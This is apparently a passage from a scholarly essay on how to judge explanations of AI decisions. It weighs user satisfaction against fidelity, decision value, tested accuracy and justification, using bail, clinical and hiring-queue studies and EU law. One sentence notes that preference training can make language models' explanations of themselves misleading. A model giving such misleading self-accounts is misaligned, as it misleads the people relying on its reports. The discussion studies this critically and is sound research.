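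The misleading bail explanation is simple and predicts the model's outputs well, and it would be the best of the three if we judged it by the law students' approval. But it hides the effect of race, which is the pattern the students wanted to know about, and puts jail history in its place. On Fleisher's account, we can therefore criticise it as a distortion without requiring every explanation to be perfectly faithful.

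### Explanations at the level of reasons

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli asks only what people need to assess whether an automated decision was justified. When a town council bans tall buildings, residents want to know what the councillors were trying to achieve and what they believed, perhaps that the ban would protect local parks. We accept such explanations from people even though they leave out almost everything that happened in the brain. Zerilli argues that if a machine takes over a person's role in making decisions, we should normally hold it to the same standard.

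Zerilli draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". A chess program's next move is much easier to predict by treating the program as a player that wants to win than by tracing its electronics. We can treat it this way without thinking that it literally wants anything, as long as doing so makes its behaviour easier to predict.

On this view, an explanation needs to be brief and to support accurate predictions. Suppose a neural network that assesses prisoners for parole has learned to rate people as high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence is more serious than 8 on a ten-point scale. Someone who knows this rule can predict a low-risk rating for an 18-year-old whose offence is a 7, and can argue about whether the rule is fair. In another of Zerilli's examples, LIME revealed that a model classified animals as wolves or huskies based on whether there was snow in the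 background. This was enough to show that the model's classifications were unjustified, without any account of its internal calculations.

Zerilli accepts that some situations call for deeper explanations. These include cases where a short explanation doesn't predict well, where developers need to repair a fault, or where the model relies on a puzzling correlation, like the pneumonia model that linked asthma with a lower risk of death.

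The bail study is a problem for this view. The misleading explanation is brief and predicts 98.2% of the model's outputs, so it seems to meet both conditions, but it would lead people to misjudge whether the decisions were justified. Zerilli discusses the reverse case, in which an explanation cites race although the model uses only criminal history and age. Zerilli calls this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts well, because it reveals a real connection between race and the scores.

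Zerilli could reply that an explanation must also predict what would happen in unfamiliar cases and cite factors that actually affected the output. If we changed only a defendant's race, the bail model's output could change while the misleading explanation predicted no change. This reply works, but it reintroduces much of the fidelity requirement.

Zerilli also assumes that machine-learning systems are too simple to have deceptive motives, so their "reasons" should be no less reliable than a person's. His argument concerns systems such as the parole network, where a separate method produces the explanations. It is less convincing for language models that explain themselves, because preference training can make their explanations misleading even if the models have no motive to deceive.

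### A defence of post hoc explanations in medicine

In 2023, Joshua Hatherley and two co-authors argued that clinicians may prefer systems they can understand. In 2025, Hatherley and different co-authors defended the use of post hoc explanations for systems that clinicians can't understand. Hatherley and colleagues accept that these explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argue that doctors can still benefit from them in three ways.

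One benefit is functional understanding, the ability to predict how a system's output will change with its input. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which some explanations improved this ability. A doctor with this understanding can better decide how much weight to give the output.

Explanations can also help doctors who use software reach more accurate conclusions. In a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists used software to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the software also highlighted the areas that had influenced its prediction. Specialists who saw explanations were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones.

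Finally, explanations can help doctors justify their decisions, especially alongside information about who built the system, how they tested it and where it fails. Hatherley and colleagues note that a good justification need not be the real reason for a decision. For example, a manager may reject a proposal because it threatens their own position but cite a lack of money, which may also be a good reason to reject it. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that the stated reason would mislead anyone who relied on it to decide what to do next, because the manager would still refuse if the money became available. Similarly, a rejected borrower who raises their income because of a false explanation may be rejected again.

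Hatherley and colleagues admit that post hoc explanations can encourage overreliance and can be biased. They reply that human experts' explanations have the same faults and that designers can reduce the risk, for instance by having doctors make their own judgement before they see the software's. The comparison with human experts shows that imperfect explanations can be worth having, but a particular explanation may still not be good enough. Hatherley and colleagues want more research into when explanations improve doctors' performance.

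### Whether these replies rescue satisfaction

All three defences allow explanations to be less than perfectly faithful, but none of them makes users' approval the test. Users could approve of an explanation that fails all the criteria these defences use instead. Fleisher requires real information about what made a difference to the output, and denies that understanding is just a feeling. Zerilli requires accurate predictions. Hatherley and colleagues point to doctors' ability to predict a system, their accuracy and the quality of their justifications.

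Since users want explanations to be true, a defender of the satisfaction account could revise it to say that a good explanation is one that would satisfy users if they knew how well it described the model. The law students would have withdrawn their approval of the bail explanation if they had seen the model's rules, but a cardiologist might still be happy with a simplified bar chart after learning exactly what it left out.

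This version is much more plausible, and it explains why some simplifications are acceptable and others aren't. But it gives up the original claim that an explanation is good to the extent that it satisfies its actual users. To apply the new version, researchers would first have to establish what the model did and tell the users, and a questionnaire can't do either. Much of the result would then depend on fidelity, and users would decide which departures from it they could tolerate.

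Given this objection, the practical claim that designers should satisfy users so that they adopt the software holds only for software that deserves to be used. In the bail study, the explanation that raised approval the most did so for a model that most of the students would have refused to deploy if they had seen how it worked.

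## The view that explanations are worth what they add to decisions

Guo and colleagues treat an explanation as information and value it by how much it can be expected to improve a decision that researchers have specified in advance. An explanation can therefore be true to the model and still have no value for that decision. For example, if a cardiologist already phones every patient whose risk score is above the threshold, a perfectly faithful bar chart may give her no reason to act differently.

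In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark*, a blog post about Guo and colleagues' framework, Jessica Hullman complains that the field has never properly established what explanations are supposed to do. Experiments often find that they don't help. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which Guo and colleagues cite, found that explanations did not significantly improve AI-assisted decisions. Such a result is hard to interpret, because the explanations may have been poor or the tasks may have left nothing for any explanation to improve. The framework, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, is meant to tell these possibilities apart.

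### State, action, payoff and signal

Guo and colleagues describe a decision in terms from statistical decision theory. The **state** is the relevant fact that the decision-maker doesn't know, such as whether a patient is ill. The **action** is what she chooses to do, such as treating the patient. The **payoff**, *u*(*a*, *s*), is a number that measures how good action *a* is when the state is *s*. The **signal** is whatever she sees before she chooses, which may include a scan, the model's prediction and an explanation.

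Researchers also need to know how often each signal goes with each state. They can then work out how well an ideal reasoner would do, meaning someone who knows all these probabilities and always picks the action with the highest average payoff. Without a signal, the ideal reasoner has to pick one action for everybody:

*R*(nothing) = max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

E stands for the average, weighted by probability. With a signal *V*, the ideal reasoner can pick a different action for each value *v* that the signal takes:

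*R*(*V*) = average over *v* of ( max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *V* = *v*] )

The value of the signal is *R*(*V*) − *R*(nothing). It is never negative for an ideal reasoner, who can always ignore the signal. It is zero when the best action is the same whatever the signal is.

### A worked example

Suppose software flags 100 patients as ill, and 60 of them are. Treating an ill patient scores 1, treating a well patient scores −1, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. A doctor who sees only the flags does best by treating all 100, for a total score of 60 − 40 = 20.

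Now the software adds an explanation to each flag. It flagged 50 of the patients because of signs in their lungs, and the other 50 because of a label that one of the hospital's scanners prints on its images.

| Reason for the flag | Ill | Well | Payoff from treating all 50 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung signs | 45 | 5 | 40 | Treat |
| Scanner label | 15 | 35 | −20 | Don't treat |

The doctor treats the first group and leaves the second alone, so the payoff rises from 20 to 40. The explanation is therefore worth 20 for these 100 patients, or 0.2 per patient. Fifteen ill patients still go untreated, and five well patients are treated unnecessarily. A doctor who knew exactly who was ill would reach a payoff of 60.

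A fluent paragraph about the software's careful examination of the lungs, identical for all 100 patients, might get top marks from the doctors on a satisfaction questionnaire. But it wouldn't help them separate the two groups, so their best policy would still be to treat everyone, and the payoff would stay at 20. On the satisfaction account, this could be the better of the two explanations, even though 35 well patients would receive treatment that the other explanation would have spared them.

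The value of the useful explanation also depends on the payoffs. If the harm of treating a well patient is only 0.2, treating the scanner group yields 15 − 7 = 8, so the doctor should treat everyone with or without the explanation, and its value is zero. If the harm is 2, she should treat nobody without the explanation and only the lung group with it, so its value is 45 − 10 = 35. Doctors in all three situations might like the explanation equally well, so one couldn't tell from their ratings where it was worth having.

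### Three ways to value an explanation

Most explanation methods compute the explanation from the patient's data and the model's prediction. Anyone who has both, and knows how they relate to illness, could therefore work out everything the explanation implies. Guo and colleagues prove that, under the definitions above, an ideal reasoner in this position gains nothing from the explanation. In the example, such a reasoner would have looked at the images, noticed the scanner label and already known that most patients with that label were well.

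Explanations can help because people aren't ideal reasoners. A tired doctor may overlook the label, or see it and not realise that it matters. Guo and colleagues say the explanation can then "unlock" information that was already in front of her. This works only if she knows something about the subject, because someone who knew nothing about scans or lung disease would have no basis for deciding that lung signs are a better reason than a printed label.

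Hullman points out that an explanation can also help more directly, by giving the probability that the prediction is correct. She finds it ironic that researchers often don't count this information as part of explainable AI.

Guo and colleagues define three quantities, which researchers are supposed to estimate in order. More invented numbers will show how they differ.

- **Theoretical value** is the most that anyone could gain from the information about each case. If an ideal reasoner who studied the images could reach a payoff of 50, the theoretical value is 50 − 20 = 30. This quantity doesn't depend on the explanation. If it is close to zero, the task is a bad place to test one.
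- **Human-complementary value** is the part of that gain which people's own decisions don't already capture. Suppose that the doctors, without any explanation, treat 70 patients, of whom 50 are ill. Their payoff is 50 − 20 = 30, and an ideal reasoner who saw only their decisions could do no better. The value still available is 50 − 30 = 20.
- **Behavioural value** is the change that the explanation actually causes, which researchers measure with an experiment. If the doctors' payoff rises from 30 to 34 when they see the explanation, its behavioural value is 4.

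A researcher who measured only the last quantity would know that the explanation added 4, but not whether that was good. Here, 4 is a fifth of the possible gain, so a better explanation or some training might achieve much more. On a task where the possible gain was only 5, adding 4 would be excellent.

The estimates are hard to make when the data are complicated. Every chest X-ray is slightly different, so a naive calculation would treat each image as a unique signal, and the ideal reasoner would appear to know every answer. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on cases they had set aside. If doctors also know things that aren't in the data, for instance from talking to the patient, the upper limit has to include the information in their decisions too.

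### What the framework finds in practice

Guo and colleagues first apply their definitions to a decision about whether to perform a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has heart disease and 0 if not, and not doing one scores 0.5. The theoretical value is about 0.12 per patient, roughly a quarter of what an ideal reasoner would score without looking at any X-ray, so explanations have room to improve the decision.

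One study compares four explanations: SHAP scores, LIME, the most similar patient with the same prediction, and the most similar patient with the opposite prediction. The two patient examples provide more information about the disease than SHAP or LIME, but all four explanations provide much less than the X-rays. To help doctors, an explanation would therefore mainly have to get them to read the images better.

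This application is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about medicine. No doctor took part, and the researchers produced the "human" decisions by applying a rule to radiology reports. They also used blood tests to establish who was ill, and a real doctor could order those tests instead of a biopsy.

The next application uses an existing experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They weren't good at this without help. Highlighting the words that most influenced a model's predictions raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, compared with 8 for showing them similar reviews and 7 for highlighting random words. The margins of error overlap, so highlighting the influential words may have helped little or no more than highlighting random ones.

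The random highlighting resembles a placebic explanation, since it contains no information about the model or the review. It still had behavioural value, perhaps because it made people read more closely, so the decision standard does not automatically reject empty explanations. The worked example shows only that a uniform explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner. With real people, researchers need a comparison like this one to learn whether the value came from the explanation's content.

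Guo and colleagues also reanalyse an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. None of the four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by more than two points. The human-complementary value of the explanations was close to zero, because people could already tell what the reviewers thought. Researchers who had calculated this beforehand could have chosen a more informative task.

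In the last application, an auditor uses descriptions of features inside a language model to decide whether the model was trained on toxic comments. Three features contain nearly all the useful information, but the auditor's accuracy kept rising slowly with more features, from no gain with one to a gain of four points with five. Guo and colleagues conclude that the auditor was leaving information unused. However, the auditor was itself a language model, so these figures don't show how people would perform.

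### Whether preferences predict decisions

Researchers could use questionnaires instead of decision experiments if the explanations people prefer were usually the ones that helped them decide. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether they are, using photographs of food, in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*.

In one experiment, 183 people predicted whether a simulated AI would decide that fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate, a simplified task of the kind Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. In the other, people made that decision themselves after seeing the AI's recommendation, and 65 of them also saw explanations. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the time.

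Each person saw two kinds of explanation. One showed four plates that the AI rated as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. The similar plates could make a mistake obvious. For instance, when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, the similar plates were full of fries.

| | Predicting the AI | Deciding about the food |
|---|---|---|
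| Preferred the AI that gave examples | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted the AI that gave examples more | 58% | 35% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong: examples | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong: ingredients | 41% | 48% |

On the simplified task of predicting the AI's output, most people preferred explanations that used examples, but the results didn't suggest that examples would be better at exposing the AI's mistakes. On the real task of making the decision, most people preferred explanations that listed ingredients. They also trusted these explanations more, even though they were worse at catching the AI's errors with them than with examples.

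The two explanations led to about the same accuracy overall, which limits the result. When the AI was right, people were correct 81% of the time with ingredients and 78% with examples, which is not a significant difference. If all mistakes are equally bad, the explanations have about equal value and people's preference didn't reflect a real difference. But the examples are better, and the preference was misleading, when following wrong advice is especially harmful, as it often is in medicine.

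Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal. People who had to predict the AI's decisions needed to study its explanations, and they liked the ones that took less thought. Those who only had to make a decision could follow the recommendation without studying the explanations. When another 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the examples, as in the simplified task. Having to talk through the explanations may have made them pay attention.

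The explanations improved decisions on average. People were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with recommendations, and 74% with recommendations and explanations.

### Ratings from health professionals

Clinicians might judge explanations more reliably, since they have more at stake and know the task. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that explanations generally increase clinicians' trust and confidence but often add mental effort. The typical study in the survey had fewer than 25 clinicians.

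Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, studied 23 health professionals using CORONET, a tool that recommends whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. The professionals saw a recommendation and a severity score for the first five invented patients. For the next five, they also saw a SHAP bar chart and a plot comparing the patient with earlier ones.

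Before the test, 20 of the 23 had said they wanted to know which features contributed to a recommendation. Yet when they got this information, satisfaction with the tool rose for only 34% of them, stayed the same for 43% and fell for 23%. When the tool agreed with them, 35% felt less reassured by it and 22% felt more reassured. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that the charts may have overloaded some participants or introduced new doubts.

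Two of the ten recommendations were wrong. CORONET assesses only the severity of COVID-19, so it advised sending home two patients who needed hospital care because of their cancer treatment. The share of professionals who overruled the advice was 35% for the first patient, whose recommendation had no explanation, and 52% for the second, whose recommendation had one. This might mean that the explanation improved decisions even though it didn't make people more satisfied on average. But the two patients had different problems, everyone saw them in the same order, and the difference amounts to four people.

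The time professionals took is also hard to interpret. Those who agreed with the tool took a median of 48 seconds per patient without explanations and 38 seconds with them. They may have used the explanations to confirm what they already thought, or they may have become faster with practice.

A larger experiment compared ratings with behaviour directly. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Seeing an AI's suggested doses shifted their fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors without advice prescribed. The shift was 85 when the suggestion came with a list of important features, so the explanation added no detectable influence.

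Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful followed the explained advice neither more nor less closely than other doctors did. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that such ratings may not be a valid way to evaluate explanations for clinical experts. The study measured the doctors' actions but not their payoff, in the decision framework's sense, because experts disagree about the right doses for sepsis. It therefore can't show whether higher ratings went with better decisions.

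### Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

Supporters of explainable AI in medicine often hope that explanations will reduce overreliance. A doctor who sees that the software based its advice on a scanner label, for example, should know to ignore the advice. To test this, researchers have to record what clinicians do when the advice is right separately from what they do when it is wrong. Otherwise, an explanation that made people follow all advice more often would look helpful in any experiment where the advice was mostly right.

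The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the largest test of this kind, a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure, using their records and chest X-rays. Some AI predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model had used. Without AI predictions, the clinicians were right 73% of the time, and the table shows how much each kind of prediction changed their accuracy.

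| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps showed that the biased models were relying on irrelevant areas, such as those with low bone density in older patients. This is the same kind of information as the scanner label in the worked example, which doubled the payoff. With the heatmaps, the clinicians recovered only about two of the eleven points they had lost. This gain wasn't statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from slight harm to a benefit of about seven points. An ideal reasoner might have learned a great deal from these heatmaps, so their potential value could have been much higher than their behavioural value.

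Part of the reason may be that clinicians don't turn to explanations when they need them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, recorded where 19 intensive-care doctors looked while they treated a mannequin in a simulated ward. The doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe than when it was safe (an average of 962 looks against 704), but nearly all the extra looks went to the recommendation. They did not look significantly more at the four explanations beside it. Their ratings of the explanations were also unrelated to how much they looked at them. The study was too small to rule out a real increase in looks at the explanations, and a doctor might need only a glance to use a clear one.

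Other experiments found that explanations help little beyond the advice itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% accurate when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not significant.

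Written explanations can make people more likely to accept advice without helping them judge it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made physicians agree more with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained significant errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which isn't specifically about clinicians, written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. Decisions improved on average, but there was no evidence that people had become better at telling good advice from bad.

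*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found a larger effect with citations, which give reasons to believe an answer rather than describe how the model reached it. Forty-six physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model's help. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the model's answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the model's answer 92% of the time without a supporting citation and 35% with one.

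The decision standard gives a way to weigh this trade-off. A supporting citation gains 43 percentage points when the model is right and loses 57 when it is wrong. If all mistakes cost the same, citations improve decisions only when the model is right in more than 57% of these disagreements. If wrong advice does more harm than good advice does good, the model has to be right more often than that. (The comparison isn't randomised. Answers with and without supporting citations concerned different questions, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.)

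Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Of the thirteen that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, explanations had the intended effect of lowering clinicians' trust in wrong advice.

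Such a count ignores the size and quality of each study, so it can't establish an average effect. But it does make it unlikely that explanations reliably protect clinicians from wrong advice or always make things worse. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

Experience may account for some of the variation. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes Xu and colleagues' experiments on skin disease, in which explanations made lay people more likely to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its mistakes. This fits Guo and colleagues' point that people need some knowledge of their own to benefit from an explanation.

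Designers can also try to reduce overreliance without changing the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* separates methods that help people understand the system from methods that make them consider the evidence for themselves. One method of the second kind is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which this led to better decisions than any other arrangement. However, Jackson and colleagues found a study in which clinicians performed better when the AI's advice came first. A hospital would have to test which order works better with its own staff and software.

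### Goods that are not payoffs

Some reasons for explaining a decision seem to have little to do with making it better. One reader of Hullman's post finds the usual justifications "too cold" and argues that it is at least slightly disrespectful to subject a person to an algorithm they can't see into. Suppose software rates a patient as unlikely to survive an operation, her surgeon agrees, and there is no other treatment. She asks why. The answer won't affect what she or the surgeon does, so it has no decision value, but most people would think she is owed an answer.

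Guo and colleagues could reply that the patient makes decisions too. She may have to decide whether to seek a second opinion, make a complaint or spend her remaining time differently. Their framework covers any decision that depends on an uncertain fact, and Hullman's examples include someone who has been refused a loan and must decide whether to change the application. Much of what we call respect consists in giving people the information they need to run their own lives, and that part has decision value if researchers count the patient's decisions as well as the doctor's.

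This reply doesn't cover a patient who has no such decision left and simply wants to know. The payoff in the framework depends only on the action and the state, so it excludes any benefit from receiving the explanation itself. Researchers could add that benefit, but they would then have to say how many correct diagnoses a respectful explanation is worth. If they added users' satisfaction in the same way, the decision standard would no longer be a rival to the satisfaction account. It seems better to admit that decision value measures one important good and leaves out others.

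A related problem is that the stated payoff can be wrong. The same reader imagines an AI counsellor that advises a student not to study physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the physics department mistreats women, some students might enrol out of indignation. Their decisions would be worse as measured by regret, but the explanation would have told them something they cared about that the measure left out.

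Doshi-Velez and Kim think explanations are needed precisely when the formal problem leaves something out, which is a serious difficulty for a method that starts by writing the problem down. Guo and colleagues can allow for uncertainty about the payoffs they have listed, for example by calculating an explanation's value over a range of payoffs for a missed diagnosis, but they can't allow for a consideration nobody has thought of. Hullman agrees that a fuller account should explain the value of explanations when the decision problem may be misspecified.

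These objections limit the decision standard but give little support to the satisfaction account. The patient might be entirely satisfied with a comforting reason the surgeon had invented, but the surgeon would not have treated her with respect. A hospital should want to know whether patients *felt* respected, and asking them is a sensible way to find out. It would still have to check separately that what it told them was true.

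## The view that testing or justification can replace explanation

Some philosophers think that a patient who asks why software ranked her below others is owed evidence that the software is usually right, rather than an explanation. Others think she is owed a good reason for how the hospital treated her. If either group is right, explanations matter less than proponents of the satisfaction account and most of its rivals assume.

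### Tested accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine already does without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. They rely on such drugs because patients improve, ideally in randomised trials. Plausible explanations have even done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, which trials later showed was false. London concludes that hospitals should choose software by its tested accuracy at a specific task.

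London applies this to the pneumonia model that linked asthma with a lower risk of death. Its predictions were accurate for patients who receive the usual care. It would be a mistake to use them to decide who needs that care, because nobody had tested the model for that task. London's answer is good, but it depends on someone noticing that the two tasks differ. A hospital that never saw the asthma rule might discover the danger only after sending some asthmatic patients home in a trial.

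Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, objects that London should compare diagnostic software with the doctor who prescribes a drug, not with the drug, because the software does part of the doctor's job. A doctor who can't say how lithium works can still say why she prescribed it, perhaps because it helped similar patients in trials, and her colleagues can assess that reason. Buijsman admits that this doesn't settle the matter, since we may trust doctors for their track record rather than for the reasons they give.

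Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base the appeal to accuracy on reliabilism, the view in the theory of knowledge that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't describe the process. On their version, a doctor is justified in believing that a program has calculated the right dose of chemotherapy if the program usually gets doses right. Evidence that it does can come from comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data, from checking that the results don't depend on a quirk of the model, from its record in use, and from experts' judgement.

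Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools can't solve the problem of opacity. Suppose a tool produces a heatmap of the parts of an image that a skin-cancer program used. The doctor needs a reason to believe the heatmap. If that reason comes from another tool, she needs a reason to believe that tool too, and so on. Buijsman replies that some explanations don't start this regress. For example, a hospital can test the counterfactual explanation that a lower potassium value would have changed the output by entering the lower value.

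A doctor with a reliable result still has to decide what to do. In one of Durán and Jongsma's examples, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe, while others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma therefore hold that reliability justifies doctors in believing a result but not, by itself, in acting on it. They want doctors to discuss the options with patients, which requires explaining the treatments rather than the algorithm.

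Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, doubt that doctors can always separate the two. A program that recommends chemotherapy may include a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth. If nobody can inspect the program, the patient can't tell whether she shares that judgement.

Véliz and colleagues add that a program's reliability can lapse. A program might correctly treat doubtful scans as more serious when patients live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later, the program may keep rating those patients' cancers as severe, and some may have surgery they don't need. Old trials of aspirin remain informative because the drug works the same way from year to year, but software needs new tests when its surroundings change. Knowing what the program relies on would help a hospital see when that has happened.

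### Reasons that support a decision

The law professor Glenn Cohen and the philosopher Boris Babic earlier criticised post hoc explanations as "fool's gold". In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) propose an alternative. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. One of their examples is John, who gives blood because he wants the blood service to test him for a disease he thinks he has. This reason explains what he did but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting other people at risk.

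Babic and colleagues think post hoc explanations are supposed to provide motivating reasons but fail to do so. In their view, people subject to automated decisions have a right to a justification, meaning normative reasons, rather than to an explanation. They compare this to how an appeal court reviews the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion without investigating what actually motivated the judge.

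Their main case is Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. A list of the inputs that lowered his position wouldn't show him that the position was fair. The people running the queue should instead refer to factors such as patients' need, chances of a successful transplant and likely years of life gained, along with principles such as never counting race. If 50 older white patients in poor health held the first 50 places and 50 younger Black patients in good health held the rest, it would be hard to justify Tom's place at number 57, however well someone explained it.

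Understanding a system can also reduce trust in it. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent and otherwise fair queue that penalises patients who drive red sports cars. Anyone who learned about this rule would trust the queue less. The example shows that understanding isn't sufficient for trust. But patients in such a queue would also have a strong reason to want an explanation, because the rule deserves their distrust and they might never discover it from a statement of the queue's aims.

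The comparison with an appeal court has a similar weakness. The trial judge wrote an opinion that committed the court to particular reasons, but an opaque algorithm gives no reasons. Hospital staff have to construct a justification afterwards, which may be a good argument for a decision that the software reached by mistake. Babic and colleagues reply that justifications may come after the fact as long as they survive scrutiny of the process and its results. This reply works better for a policy than for one patient, whose place in the queue might depend on a typing error.

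They reject justifications meant to placate people and suppress criticism, so their view is not a version of the satisfaction account. A justification can show a patient respect by acknowledging that she may not get what she needs, but it has to consist of morally sound reasons, and she may still be angry after hearing them.

### Judging outcomes instead

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, begins by saying that people want explanations of automated decisions so they can check whether a decision was fair, see what they could change to get a better result, and judge whether a system harms society. Taylor argues that these aims often require more than a list of factors that made a difference.

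Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage and tells the applicant that the cause was her lack of long-term loan history. This helps her plan, but to judge whether the refusal was fair, she also needs to know why loan history counts. It may indicate responsible borrowing, or it may merely correlate with wealth, in which case using it could entrench inequality. She is asking for the kind of reason people give for their own actions, and Taylor doubts that software has such reasons.

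The company behind the software has reasons, but often keeps them secret. Making every bank, hospital and police force disclose them would mean far more scrutiny than human bank managers ever faced. Taylor thinks this burden matters because a good thing becomes a *right* only if its value justifies the burden of providing it. She claims that the case for such a right faces serious difficulties, not that she has shown no such right exists.

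Taylor therefore recommends judging automated systems by what they do. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to object, whatever goes on inside it. In 2020, for example, automated calculations replaced final exams for many British pupils and gave lower grades to pupils from underperforming schools. The public could object to that pattern whether or not anyone had intended it.

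Taylor admits that it is unclear how well outcomes can serve all the aims behind the demand for explanations. Outcomes seem well suited to revealing unfairness between groups and harm to society. They help the mortgage applicant much less, because statistics about thousands of refusals don't show her what to change.

### Whose satisfaction counts

These proposals all concern the people affected by decisions, but in most satisfaction studies researchers question the people who operate the software.

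A hospital has 40 places in a programme that monitors heart-failure patients at home, and software ranks applicants by how much they are likely to benefit. Ms Brandt doesn't get a place. A bar chart shows that "engagement with care" did most to lower her score, followed by her kidney function and age. Her cardiologist finds this clear and plausible, since patients who miss appointments often forget to send in their readings, and gives the chart 36 out of 40 on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Ms Brandt gives the same chart 12. She doesn't know that the software calculates "engagement with care" from missed appointments, or that her record wrongly lists as missed three appointments that the clinic cancelled, so she has no way to contest the decision, even though the chart describes the model accurately.

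The cardiologist is a user of the system and Ms Brandt isn't, so the chart is excellent on a literal reading of the satisfaction account. A defender could count everyone the decision affects, but would then need a rule for combining their ratings. If 20 cardiologists rate the chart 36 and five refused patients rate it 12, the average is 31.2, and the hospital could raise it by surveying more cardiologists. Using the lowest rating instead would be no better, because some applicants will reject any truthful account of why they were refused.

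The hospital's managers and the regulator may also disagree. The managers might like the chart because it attracts few complaints, while the regulator might dislike it because it doesn't show how often the software is wrong.

The defender's best option is to give each audience its own explanation, much as people who tie explainability to a purpose would recommend. This works when the audiences need different information. But Ms Brandt needs to know about the missed appointments, and the managers may not want her to find out, because she would complain. A defender who says her claim comes first is appealing to what the hospital owes her, and no set of ratings can establish what it owes her.

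Testing and justification leave her with problems too. If tests show that the software ranks 85% of applicants correctly, she still can't tell whether she is among the other 15%. An audit of outcomes might show that the hospital refuses shift workers unusually often, but it could easily miss scattered errors in patients' records. A justification would help her more, because the hospital would have to defend using attendance to allocate places, and she could reply that this penalises people who can't leave work. But to correct her own record, she needs to know which facts about her the software used.

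### What EU law requires

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. Under Article 13, people subject to certain automated decisions should receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". Taylor wrote in 2023 that whether the GDPR creates a right to explanation is legally controversial. Under one of the GDPR's recitals, which help in interpreting the law, information about the use of personal data should be accessible, easy to understand and in plain language.

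Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is more explicit. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The organisation using the system must provide the explanation, rather than the company that built it.

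The right covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, with some exceptions. Leaseurope, an industry body, notes that software for assessing people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, so the right could help someone who was refused a loan. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, also lists access to essential services, which might cover Ms Brandt's hospital.

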